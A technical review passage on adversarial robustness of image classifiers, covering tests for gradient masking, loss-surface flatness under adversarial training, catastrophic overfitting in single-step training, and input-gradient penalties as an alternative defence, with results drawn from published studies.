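| PixelDefend | Redraws the image with a generative model | 46% | 9% |

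Adversarial training as used by Mądry and colleagues was one of the two defences without obfuscated gradients, and it kept 47% accuracy. Adding thermometer encoding reduced that to 30%. Athalye and colleagues attribute the drop to training against a weak attack, which did not make the network robust to a stronger one. Masking can therefore weaken a working defence as well as make its robustness harder to measure accurately.

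### Tests for masking

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs, which many later papers use as a checklist:

- Single-step attacks do better than multi-step ones.
- Black-box attacks, which use only the network's outputs or transfer examples from another network, do better than white-box attacks, which use its weights and gradients.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images.
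- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger limit does not make attacks more successful.

Any of these shows that something is wrong with the attack. Their absence proves much less, as Athalye and colleagues themselves warned.

The FGSM-trained network in Gomes's study passes the comparison of single-step and multi-step attacks because PGD does far better against it than FGSM. Gomes therefore also treats an unusually large gap between the two attacks as a warning sign. If the gradient is exactly zero, both attacks fail and the comparison gives no information.

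Black-box attacks exposed the masked TRADES run and the thermometer encoding. Against the encoding, examples transferred from another network cut accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%. This test works only if the black-box attack is strong enough. Gomes tested two published defences, Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation, with a black-box attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs. At 8/255, their accuracy was 67.0% and 73.0%, almost the same as under PGD (67.5% and 73.5%), but AutoAttack reduced both to 39.0%. Transferred examples can also be too weak. To make examples transfer almost every time from an ordinary network to a distilled one, Carlini and Wagner had to make the wrong class's logit exceed the others by 40 on the ordinary network, twice the margin they needed between two ordinary networks.

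With no limit on the perturbation, an attacker can turn every image the same grey, so an attack that still fails must be faulty. By this test, the attack on the ballot network that kept 100% accuracy at 255/255 was faulty. So was the attack on another ballot network, a VGG-16, whose accuracy fell to 0% at 64/255 and then rose to 45.3% at 255/255. *Keep It Real* (2025) argues that if a model fails consistently at large limits, its robustness at small ones is more likely to be genuine. Feature Scatter is a counterexample, because unlimited PGD reduced its accuracy to 0.0%, yet PGD at 8/255 overstated its accuracy by 28.5 points.

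*Keep It Real* runs a more direct check by replacing a defence's gradient with random noise. For one defence, which passes images through a learned compression model, the attack did about as well with noise as with the real gradient, so the gradient gave the attack little useful information.

Random sampling will seldom find an adversarial perturbation, because random noise has so little effect in thousands of dimensions. Replacing cross-entropy with a loss based on logits is more useful. It avoids saturation, but it can't smooth a jagged loss surface. The masked TRADES run scored 18.9% under APGD with AutoAttack's logit ratio and 19.2% with cross-entropy, both well above the 12.2% it scored under Square Attack. One logit-based version of the pixel-changing attack also failed on distilled networks, because it gave all logit changes equal weight. It would reject a pixel that helped the target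 class if the same pixel also raised the logit of a class with no chance of being predicted.

A defence can pass every test on the checklist even when its apparent gains come from masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* with Parametric Noise Injection, which adds random noise inside the network and had passed all five tests. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes, with and without the noise. At 4/255, the noise raised accuracy under PGD from 50.9% to 60.6%. When the attack averaged each gradient over 25 random draws (EOT), the noisy network's accuracy was 44.5%, lower than that of the network without noise. They recommend adding EOT to the checklist, but do not expect even that to catch every case.

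Recent papers still use tests of this kind. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that attacks on its defence succeed more often with more steps and larger perturbation limits, and that Square Attack is the weakest of the four attacks in AutoAttack. These results rule out the crudest failures.

*DRIFT* (2025) instead compares the computed gradient with the measured change in loss over short steps in random directions. The two agree closely for its defence, which shows that the gradient is correct but not that it is useful to an attacker. For example, a saturated network has a correct gradient that is almost zero. The steps were also at most 0.01 long in l2, while an l-infinity perturbation of 4/255 on a 224 × 224 colour image can have an l2 length of about 6.

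### Measuring masking by degree

The checklist gives only yes-or-no answers, so Gomes tried five measures that could rank networks by how much they mask their gradients. The two that worked best were the cosine similarity between the perturbations that FGSM and PGD produce for the same image, and the similarity between successive PGD perturbations. Both are high when the gradient at the image points in a direction that remains useful to an attack further from the image.

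At 8/255, the FGSM-PGD similarity was 0.72 for a PGD-trained network, 0.48 for Feature Scatter, 0.07 for the network trained with FGSM at 16/255 and 0.06 for an ordinary network with no defence. A low value therefore indicates an irregular loss surface, which undefended networks also have. Gomes judged the measures partly by how well they tracked the accuracy gap between FGSM and PGD, which favours a measure that compares those same two attacks. The values also depend on the architecture, so each new design needs a robust network for comparison.

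Li and colleagues use the First-Order Stationary Condition (FOSC), which checks whether an attack has finished its work. If PGD ends at the point x_k and the gradient there is g, then for an l-infinity limit

FOSC = ε‖g‖₁ − g·(x_k − x)

FOSC estimates how much further the loss could rise within the allowed neighbourhood, using a linear approximation at x_k. A high value means that the attack stopped at a poor point. In the masked TRADES runs, FOSC jumped in the same epoch in which the gradients at successive attack steps became inconsistent, while PGD accuracy changed only slightly. Li and colleagues therefore monitor FOSC during training and add Gaussian noise to the inputs whenever it exceeds a threshold.

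If saturation reduces g to zero, however, FOSC is also zero, the same value as for a perfectly successful attack. FOSC is suited to jagged surfaces, but detecting saturation also requires a logit-based loss.

In *Auto-ART*, Talluri (2026) builds FOSC into an automatic check that runs before attacks that need more compute, and reports that 92% of the configurations it flagged did have masked gradients. The other 8% were false alarms, but the figure does not show how many masked networks the check missed, which matters more to anyone who relies on a pass result.

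## Does adversarial training flatten the loss surface?

Adversarial training with a multi-step attack makes the loss surface much flatter around the unperturbed input, in both slope and curvature. Single-step training has the same effect at first, but it can abruptly make the surface jagged and leave the network with no robustness. A few papers report that adversarial training raises gradient norms or sharpens the loss surface, mostly because they measure different quantities.

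### Slope

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues averaged the l1 norm of the loss gradient over 10,000 ImageNet images. They used public networks of three architectures: the convolutional ResNet-50 and two sizes of the Swin transformer. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for ordinary training and the second for adversarial training.

| Architecture | Mean l1 gradient norm | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy at 4/255 |
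|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3,013 and 57 | 76.35% and 63.99% | 0.00% and 34.96% |
| Swin-B | 3,892 and 37 | 84.84% and 76.86% | 0.00% and 56.16% |
| Swin-L | 2,408 and 34 | 86.13% and 78.53% | 0.00% and 59.56% |

The adversarially trained networks have gradient norms 53 to 104 times smaller than those of their counterparts trained without adversarial examples. The exact ratios mean little, because smaller logits could account for some of the difference and the two networks in a pair may also differ in other ways. But rescaling the logits cannot explain the gain in robust accuracy, and the norm also fell when Lunk and colleagues varied only the strength of adversarial training.

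Gradient norms also differ between images within one network. For the adversarially trained ResNet-50, the mean was 11.8 on images it still classified correctly after ten steps of PGD and 86.8 on the rest. For the Swin networks, the second mean was 7 to 11 times the first. The averages are consistent only if the second group includes images that the network misclassified without any attack, which make up about 60% of that group for the ResNet-50. A misclassified image tends to have a large loss gradient anyway, since the softmax gives its correct class a low probability. The gap therefore isn't clear evidence that the gradient at an image predicts how easy that image is to attack.

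### Curvature

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured curvature in the same network before and after adversarial training. They continued training an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 on DeepFool examples, for 20 passes through CIFAR-10 or 10 passes through SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. Starting from a trained network helped separate the effect of the adversarial examples from the other effects of training from scratch.

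They estimated how the second-derivative matrix H acts on a direction z from the change in the gradient over a small step h:

Hz ≈ [∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)] / h

They used these products to estimate all 3,072 eigenvalues at each of 100 random test images, then averaged the results. In the original networks, a few eigenvalues were large and the rest were close to zero. The further training greatly reduced the large eigenvalues on both datasets.

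Eigenvalues of the loss depend on the scale of the logits, as gradient norms do. A comparison of weak and strong attacks depends on it much less. If the loss is linear, extra steps gain nothing over FGSM, so a small gap between FGSM and PGD is a sign of low curvature. These are the CIFAR-10 accuracies under perturbations of up to 4/255:

| Network | FGSM | DeepFool | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
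|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.0% | 11.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| After adversarial training | 61.0% | 57.5% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

The gap between FGSM and 20-step PGD shrank from 37.8 points to 4.1. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that the second network is more robust but, in a sense, easier to attack, because a simple method does nearly as well as one that takes more computation. All four attacks use gradients, so these results don't rule out some gradient masking.

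### The number of attack steps

Whether adversarial training flattens the loss surface depends on how well the training attack solves the inner maximization problem. Qin and colleagues trained a large CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps of PGD and tracked the local linearity measure, which is the largest gap between the loss and its linear approximation. They then tested each network with a strong attack that targets every wrong class.

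| Training steps | Local linearity measure | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 10 | 84.42% | 0.0% |
| 2 | about 10 | 83.67% | 0.0% |
| 4 | about 0.1 | 87.70% | 45.91% |
| 8 | about 0.1 | 87.20% | 46.03% |
| 16 | about 0.1 | 86.78% | 46.14% |

An error is possible once the loss reaches 0.69. A departure of 10 from the straight-line prediction is far larger than that, so the gradient at the image is almost useless for predicting the loss nearby. The prediction is still useful when the departure is only 0.1. The change between 2 and 4 attack steps is abrupt. Going from 4 to 16 steps adds only 0.23 points of robust accuracy and takes about four times as much computation for the attack.

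The linearity figures come from training images, where the surface is likely to be flattest. But Qin and colleagues also checked test images after training and again found much larger values with two steps than with 20.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step adversarial training usually fails suddenly. The network becomes more robust for part of the run, and then its accuracy under multi-step attacks drops to nearly zero, often within one epoch. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. The single-step attack, FGSM, relies on the loss being nearly linear, so a network can reduce its training loss either by becoming robust or by bending the loss surface so that one full-length step lands where the loss is low.

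Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded such a collapse in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. For about 23 passes through the training data, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM. Then PGD accuracy fell from 40.1% to 0.0% while FGSM accuracy jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Gradient alignment, the average cosine similarity between the gradients at an image and at a random point within ε of it, fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the collapse. For a linear loss, it equals 1.

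Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, saw the same pattern with a different measure, the error of the straight-line prediction averaged over the training set. This error jumped when training collapsed, but stayed negligible throughout a run of TRADES with a multi-step attack. Multi-step training is not always safe, though, since some of the TRADES runs on CIFAR-100 described earlier also ended in masking.

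*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) also reports that clean images lie much closer to the decision boundary after catastrophic overfitting, and that small perturbations can then cause more errors than large ones. A likely reason is that the network has formed a new region of correct classification around the FGSM examples, but misclassifies points between that region and the clean images, where a shorter step lands.

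A popular remedy is to start FGSM from a random point within ε of the image. Its proponents thought it worked by making the training perturbations more diverse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running ten-step PGD training with every perturbation restricted to the corners of the allowed cube, where each coordinate changes by exactly ε. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, against 50.48% without the restriction, so diversity was not essential.

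They propose instead that the random start helps because it shortens the perturbation. With the recommended settings at 8/255, the average l2 length drops to that of a plain FGSM step of about 7/255. If the error of the straight-line prediction grows with the square of the length, this reduces the error by about a quarter. Plain FGSM training with a 7/255 step and no randomness reached 45.35% robust accuracy, compared with 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for the full 8/255 step. They stopped all three runs early, before any collapse. The random start also only postpones collapse, raising the largest workable limit from 6/255 to 9/255. At 10/255, robust accuracy was zero.

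A steeper loss surface makes the collapse more likely. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) divided the CIFAR-10 training images into subsets by gradient norm and ran single-step adversarial training on each. As the step size increased, the subsets with the largest norms collapsed first.

The collapse can also happen in shallow networks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced it in a network with one convolutional layer and a few filters, where a single filter was enough to make the loss highly non-linear near an image. They also prevented it in deep networks by penalizing misaligned gradients, which is good evidence that misalignment helps cause the collapse.

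### What starts the collapse

This leaves open why a network that is already robust would lose its robustness. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, repeated plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 and saved the weights every 100 batches, along with a running average of them. Between two successive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights kept a robust accuracy of 44% to 46% throughout.

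Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from their averaged values to their current ones, recomputing the FGSM attack at each point. On paths that ended after the collapse, robust accuracy lost between 69% and 77% of its value, yet the training loss never varied by more than 7.5%. A path of nearly constant training loss can therefore connect two sets of weights even when one has a smooth loss surface over the input and the other a jagged one. Because the training loss changes so little along the path, training does little to move the weights back.

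Pan attributes the movement to training noise, which the running average cancels out. This explanation is less secure than the measurements because it assumes that the drift has no persistent direction, and Pan states that this assumption fails for plain FGSM training, the method used in these measurements. Resetting the weights to their average did not prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, but it did in every run of a modified single-step method. Without the resets, half of that method's CIFAR-10 runs had collapsed.

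Other recent explanations concern what the network learns. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that a network has learned to associate with a particular answer. On this account, the FGSM perturbation becomes a weak trigger that helps the network recognise the class, which would explain why FGSM accuracy can exceed clean accuracy. These explanations are compatible, because a drift of the weights could produce both the lost features and the trigger, but nobody has yet shown which change comes first.

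### Reports of rising gradient norms

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, who measured the same l1 norm as Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, found that it rose on test images over the course of a training run while it fell on training images. This doesn't contradict the claim that adversarial training lowers the norm relative to ordinary training, because it compares earlier and later stages of the same run. Networks with stronger PGD training still ended with lower norms on the test images.

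The gap between training images and new ones matters because it persisted under PGD training. Flatness around the training images carries over only partly to new images, so measuring it on training images alone will overstate it. The ImageNet gradient norms and curvature estimates above come from images outside the training set.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that the gradient at a test image was on average half as large as the gradients at nearby points. A small gradient at the image can therefore make the surface seem flatter than it is, even for very small perturbations. They suggest this may be why adversarial training works better with multi-step attacks than with single-step ones.

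Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025) appear to report the opposite of the ImageNet result in *The Easy Path to Robustness*. To find small subsets of the training data that are good for training robust networks, they score each image by its average input gradient norm. On CIFAR-100, adversarial training shifted the distribution of these scores upwards.

Their score differs from the norms above in that it uses the l2 norm, covers training images, and averages over all passes of the training run, including early ones when the network has learned little. Most importantly, the published comparison uses normalised scores. Suppose that three images have gradient norms of 1, 2 and 10 after ordinary training and 0.2, 0.6 and 1 after adversarial training. If we divide each set by its largest value, the average is 0.43 after ordinary training and 0.60 after adversarial training. An increase in the normalised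 scores therefore shows that the average norm has risen relative to the largest, which can happen even when all the norms fall sharply.

### Flatness over the weights

The evidence that adversarial training flattens the loss surface over the weights is much weaker. Plots by Yu and colleagues showed no obvious difference between ordinary and adversarial training, and other studies have found that adversarial training sharpens the surface.

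In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Through Loss Landscape Geometries*, Prabhu, Xu and colleagues (2019) found that adversarial training with each of three attacks made the loss surface sharper, although they had expected it to become flatter. They trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, then for 200 more epochs on an equal mix of clean images and adversarial examples, and plotted the loss along two directions in weight space. FGSM examples produced the sharpest surface, followed by PGD examples and then by examples that move pixels instead of recolouring them.

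This is weak evidence about adversarial training in the usual sense. Prabhu and colleagues made one adversarial example per training image before further training began, so the network was never trained on attacks against its current weights. The network trained on FGSM examples scored 75.23% under FGSM and 12.11% under PGD. They also judged sharpness by eye, and they warn that training from scratch might give a different surface.

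*Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* (Kanai, Yamada and colleagues, 2021) gives a theoretical reason why the loss might be flat over the input but rough over the weights. The paper analyses the adversarial loss, which is the highest loss within the allowed neighbourhood of an image. The worst perturbation changes with the weights, and the faster it changes, the less smooth the adversarial loss can be over the weights.

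For a linear classifier under an l-infinity limit, the worst perturbation depends only on the signs of the weights. When a weight changes sign, the matching coordinate of the perturbation jumps from one end of its range to the other, and the loss gradient with respect to the weights can jump too. Under an l2 limit, the perturbation changes smoothly with the weights as long as the weight vector stays away from zero.

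In a deep network, the worst perturbation may lie inside the neighbourhood, at a peak of the loss. In one dimension, let the loss near the peak be wδ − ½hδ², where w depends on the weights and h is the curvature. The peak is at δ = w/h. Raising w by 0.01 moves the peak by 0.01 if h is 1 and by 0.1 if h is 0.1, so a flatter peak moves further. This is consistent with earlier experiments, cited by Kanai and colleagues, in which adversarial training sharpened the adversarial loss as a function of the weights. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the ordinary loss as the input changes, so their results do not conflict with this.

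*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) connects the two kinds of curvature in the other direction. It builds on the known result that ordinary training with a large learning rate tends to settle in regions that are flat over the weights. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a larger learning rate also lowers the expected largest eigenvalue of the second-derivative matrix over the input. The conditions include a smooth loss, training that has nearly converged, and a ratio of layer outputs to weights and gradients that does not fall as the learning rate rises.

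Their experiments measure the stability of attributions, which are maps of how much each pixel contributed to a classifier's answer. The input gradient is one such map, and its stability reflects curvature. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, they scored how far an attacker could turn the input gradient of a ResNet-50. The score averaged 0.61 after ordinary training, 0.21 after adversarial training and 0.10 after ordinary training with a large learning rate, though it varied widely between images. The drop from 0.61 to 0.21 is further evidence that adversarial training reduces curvature over the input.

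None of these scores measures robust accuracy. A gradient can keep its direction but be so large that a small perturbation changes the classifier's prediction. The theorem compares learning rates in ordinary training, so it does not predict how adversarial training affects either surface.

### Cause or by-product

A robust network's flatter loss surface is not necessarily the reason it is robust. Adversarial training lowers the highest loss near each training image. If it keeps that loss below 0.69 everywhere within an l-infinity distance of 8/255, the cross-entropy loss can rise by at most 0.69 from its value at the image, because it is never negative. Its average slope along any straight path from the image to the edge of this neighbourhood is then at most 0.69/(8/255), or about 22 per unit of l-infinity distance. Some flattening therefore follows from robustness, however the network became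 robust. This bound still allows steep ripples in the loss, so it does not imply the low gradient norms and eigenvalues.

The timing of catastrophic overfitting is only weak evidence about its cause. In Pan's runs, the cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before PGD accuracy collapsed. But accuracy changes only when an image crosses the decision boundary, so it could lag behind the cosine similarity even if one underlying change drives both. Images with the smallest margins tended to fail first, as expected if robustness had been eroding gradually.

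Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues recognised that their curvature measurements could not show that a flatter loss surface causes robustness, because adversarial training might produce robustness in some more complicated way and flatten the surface as a side effect. A better test is to train networks for flatness directly, without adversarial examples, and then attack them.

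## Training with a penalty on the input gradient

Penalising large input gradients during training can make a network robust without using adversarial examples. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, one network trained this way reached 92% of the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network with the same architecture. However, the method works badly with ReLUs and falls further behind adversarial training as the perturbations grow.

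### Double backpropagation

Gradient regularisation adds a penalty to the ordinary loss, so that training minimises the average over the training images of

ℓ(x) + λ‖g‖²

where g is the input gradient at the unperturbed image and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Some versions leave out the square, and the choice of norm depends on the attack that the network should resist.

Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun introduced the l2 version in 1991, long before the work on adversarial examples. They argued that a network should generalise better if it reacts less to small changes in its input.

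Training needs the derivative of the penalty with respect to every weight, but the penalty already consists of derivatives. Drucker and LeCun's method, double backpropagation, therefore differentiates twice:

1. Run the network forward on the image and compute the loss.
2. Go backwards through the network to compute g, keeping a record of every operation on the way.
3. Compute the penalty from g and add it to the loss.
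4. Differentiate the total with respect to the weights, going back through the recorded operations of step 2 as well as those of step 1.

For the squared l2 norm, the derivative of the penalty with respect to a weight θ_j is

2λ (g_1 ∂²ℓ/∂θ_j∂x_1 + … + g_d ∂²ℓ/∂θ_j∂x_d)

Each second derivative here measures how one coordinate of the input gradient changes with the weight. A CIFAR-10 network with ten million weights has about 30 billion of these derivatives, but step 4 computes only their weighted sums, which takes far less computation.

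In a one-weight example of the calculation, the model outputs wx, the target is y and the loss is ½(wx − y)². With w = 2 and x = y = 1, the loss is 0.5 and its slope in x is (wx − y)w = 2. The slope changes with w at a rate of 2wx − y = 3, so the squared slope changes at a rate of 2 × 2 × 3 = 12. Lowering w by 0.01 reduces the squared slope from 4 to about 3.88.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues count five passes through the network per batch for gradient regularisation, compared with two for ordinary training and eight for adversarial training with three steps of PGD. On their hardware, a batch took 1.85 seconds with gradient regularisation, 0.75 seconds with ordinary training and 2.94 seconds with adversarial training.

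### The first-order equivalence

For small enough perturbations, training on adversarial examples amounts to penalising the dual norm of the gradient. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove this for an equal mix of clean and perturbed images, where the objective for one image is

½ [ℓ(x) + ℓ(x + δ)]

and δ is the perturbation of size ε that raises the loss most. To first order, it raises the loss by ε‖g‖\*. Substituting ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖\* for ℓ(x + δ) gives

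½ [ℓ(x) + ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖\*] = ℓ(x) + (ε/2)‖g‖\*

which is the ordinary loss plus a gradient penalty of strength ε/2. Training on perturbed images alone doubles the strength to ε.

The weight updates also agree to first order. FGSM training holds δ = ε sign(g) fixed while it updates the weights, but the derivative of g·δ still equals that of ε‖g‖₁, because a small enough change in the weights doesn't alter the sign of any non-zero coordinate of g.

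The norm in this result is not squared. Finlay and Oberman derive the squared version by replacing the attacker's fixed limit with a penalty of ‖δ‖²/(2s), where a larger s penalizes perturbations less. If the loss is linear, the attacker's best perturbation has size s‖g‖\*, and the attacker's gain, meaning the rise in loss minus the penalty, is (s/2)‖g‖\*². If the loss also curves upwards, with curvature of at most C, the gain is at most (λ/2)‖g‖\*² with λ = s/(1 − sC). For an s of 0.1, λ is 0.1 without curvature and 0.2 with a curvature of 5. At a curvature of 10 the bound becomes infinite, and no penalty on the gradient can replace the attack.

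The version with a fixed limit also fails when the loss is curved. The two objectives differ by half the amount by which the loss at x + δ departs from its linear approximation. For the networks of Qin and colleagues, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, the difference is at most about 0.05 after training with four or more attack steps, but up to about 5 after training with one or two.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradient penalties closely matched adversarial training, which supports their equivalence for small perturbations. When networks trained with the two methods were equally vulnerable, they also had nearly the same clean accuracy.

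### An early test on small images

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested double backpropagation as a defence on MNIST digits, greyscale SVHN house numbers and notMNIST, a collection of letters in many fonts. Their networks had two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. For comparison, they also trained one network without a defence, one with defensive distillation at a temperature of 50, and one on a mix of clean images and FGSM examples with a perturbation limit of 0.3.

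They then made FGSM examples against each network and tested every network on all of them. On examples made against other networks, the gradient penalty did best at large perturbations, though adversarial training was sometimes slightly better at perturbation sizes up to 0.3. Examples made against the penalised network fooled it, and they fooled all the other networks about equally well. On SVHN, a network with both defences was the most robust to FGSM examples made against itself and against the other networks, except those made against a penalised network.

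Ross and Doshi-Velez's tests are too weak to establish their conclusion that the penalty increases robustness at least as much as adversarial training. The accuracy comparisons rely on single-step attacks, and the adversarially trained network was also trained on single-step attacks, which often gives no protection against attacks that take more steps. Ross and Doshi-Velez also chose λ for its accuracy on transferred FGSM examples, provided that clean accuracy stayed within 3% of normal, which favours the penalty in the test where it did best.

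Eleven people each judged 30 images from two iterative attacks, because the altered images often looked like the attacker's target class. On MNIST, the target class was their most common answer for 16.4% of the images made against a penalised network and 2.0% of those made against an undefended one. On SVHN the figures were 46.3% and 40.0%. This suggests that fooling a penalised network takes more meaningful changes, but the study was small, and the differences in how often people found a mistake unreasonable had p-values of 0.07 and 0.08.

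### Penalising the logits instead of the loss

A saturated softmax shrinks the loss gradient, so training can reduce the penalty by making the network more confident without making the logits more stable. A Jacobian penalty prevents this by penalizing the derivatives of every logit with respect to every input. Computing these derivatives exactly takes one backward pass per class, or 1,000 passes for ImageNet.

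Hein and Andriushchenko's version penalises the differences between the logits' gradients, which appear in their bound on the adversarial distance. In the comparison by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, this penalty at high strengths gave a much worse trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability than a penalty on the loss gradient. One possible reason is that it restricts all pairs of classes, including those the network would never confuse on a given image.

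### The finite-difference shortcut

Finlay and Oberman avoid the second round of differentiation by estimating the slope from two values of the loss:

1. Compute g with an ordinary backward pass and divide it by its l2 norm to get a direction u.
2. Treat u as a constant and compute the loss at x + hu, where h is a small step.
3. Use the squared ratio [(ℓ(x + hu) − ℓ(x))/h]² as the penalty, and differentiate it with respect to the weights by ordinary backpropagation.

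For l-infinity attacks, u is the gradient's sign vector divided by √d, and the ratio estimates the gradient's l1 norm divided by √d. On CIFAR-10 networks, the shortcut was about 50% faster than double backpropagation.

In the one-weight example, a step of 0.01 gives a slope of 2.02 instead of 2. The extra 0.02 comes from the curvature of the loss, so the penalty also discourages upward curvature. Finlay and Oberman consider this an advantage, but the effect must be very local. Their step of 0.01 moves each of the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.05 brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1, whereas an attack at 8/255 moves them about 170 times as far.

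If the step were as long as the attack's perturbation, ℓ(x + hu) − ℓ(x) would equal the rise in loss that FGSM training penalises. One-step adversarial training is therefore a gradient penalty with a very long finite difference, which no longer measures the slope at the image if the loss surface curves over that distance.

The next table gives the l-infinity results on CIFAR-10, for networks with ReLUs. The penalty acts on the squared l1 norm.

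| Training | Clean error | Error at 2/255 | Error at 8/255 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.36% | 70.82% | 98.94% | 2.06 hours |
| Adversarial, 2/255 | 6.17% | 16.80% | 53.90% | 10.82 hours |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 16.33% | 22.86% | 46.02% | 12.10 hours |
| Gradient penalty, strength 0.1 | 6.45% | 24.92% | 70.41% | 5.22 hours |
| Gradient penalty, strength 1 | 9.02% | 18.47% | 58.69% | 5.15 hours |

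The stronger penalty cuts the error at 8/255 from 98.94% to 58.69%, which is good evidence that flattening the loss at clean images makes a network more robust. But the network adversarially trained at 2/255 has a lower error than the penalised one in all three columns, so the penalty's only advantage here is that training with it takes less than half as long.

On ImageNet, Finlay and Oberman trained a ResNet-50 with a penalty on the squared l2 norm of the input gradient. Training took 33.9 hours instead of 20.3. At a perturbation size of 2/255, the stronger penalty reduced top-five error from 90.21% to 52.79%. At 8/255, it was still 95.93%.

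### A transformer on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues came much closer to adversarial training with a Swin-B transformer. They started from a network already trained on ImageNet and trained it for 100 more epochs to minimise

0.8 ℓ(x) + 1.2 (ε/σ)‖g‖₁

with ε = 4/255. The constant σ = 0.225 converts pixel values into the network's rescaled inputs, so (ε/σ)‖g‖₁ is the rise in loss that the gradient predicts for an attack at 4/255. Training on perturbed images alone would, to first order, give the loss and its predicted rise equal weight. Here the rise has 1.5 times the weight of the loss, which corresponds to adversarial training at 6/255.

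They compared the result with adversarial training from the same starting point, using three steps of PGD at 4/255. These are the accuracies under AutoAttack:

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The gap between the two defences grows from 0.4 points at 1/255 to 4.5 points at 4/255, as expected if the penalty protects only as far as the straight-line approximation holds. The gap at the smaller limits might have been wider if the adversarial training had also used a smaller limit. Raising the penalty weight to 1.4 increased accuracy at 4/255 to about 52.5% but lowered clean accuracy to about 76.2%.

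Gradient masking probably does not explain these figures, because adding attacks to AutoAttack, or doubling the steps of its gradient attacks, lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 points. *RobustBench* also lists a Swin-B from this work, and *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports an outside test of it on 1,000 ImageNet images. The model scored 79.1% on clean images and 53.1% under AutoAttack, with a sampling error of about 1.6 points. Its identifier does not show which training variant it is, so this result supports the general level of robustness more than the exact figure of 51.58%.

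Training with the penalty took 63% as long as three-step adversarial training. By the same count of passes, single-step adversarial training would be faster still, at four passes per batch instead of five. But when Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tried single-step training on the transformer, the training collapsed after 43 epochs. At epoch 57, the network classified 52% of images correctly under FGSM but only 9.78% under 100 steps of PGD. Training with the gradient penalty never collapsed in this way.

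On CIFAR-10, a small residual network had higher clean accuracy when trained with the penalty than with adversarial training (77.74% against 69.81%), but lower accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 (39.60% against 42.05%). The adversarially trained network is a weak baseline, well below the leaderboard's average for defended CIFAR-10 models.

### Why the activation function matters

Earlier gradient penalties had done poorly on ImageNet. To find out why, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues took a trained ResNet-50 and replaced its ReLUs with GeLUs or SiLUs, two similar functions without the sharp corner at zero. This reduced clean accuracy to 0%, so they retrained each version, including the one with ReLUs, for three epochs. They then trained copies for 50 epochs with each defence.

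| Activation | Penalty: clean | Penalty: AutoAttack, 4/255 | Adversarial: clean | Adversarial: AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GeLU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Training with the gradient penalty comes within three points of the robust accuracy of adversarial training when the network uses GeLUs, but with ReLUs it sharply lowers even clean accuracy, which means that training itself has failed. Adversarial training depends less on the activation and gains only one or two points from a smooth one.

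According to Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, the failure occurs because the input gradient of a ReLU network jumps as the weights change, so gradient descent on the penalty is not guaranteed to work. For example, suppose a ReLU unit receives an input of 0.5, and lowering its bias lowers this input by the same amount. A ReLU has a slope of 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so lowering the bias by 0.1 leaves the slope at 1, while lowering it by 0.6 changes the slope to 0. The derivative of the slope with respect to the bias is zero on both sides of the jump, so double backpropagation does not account for the jump.

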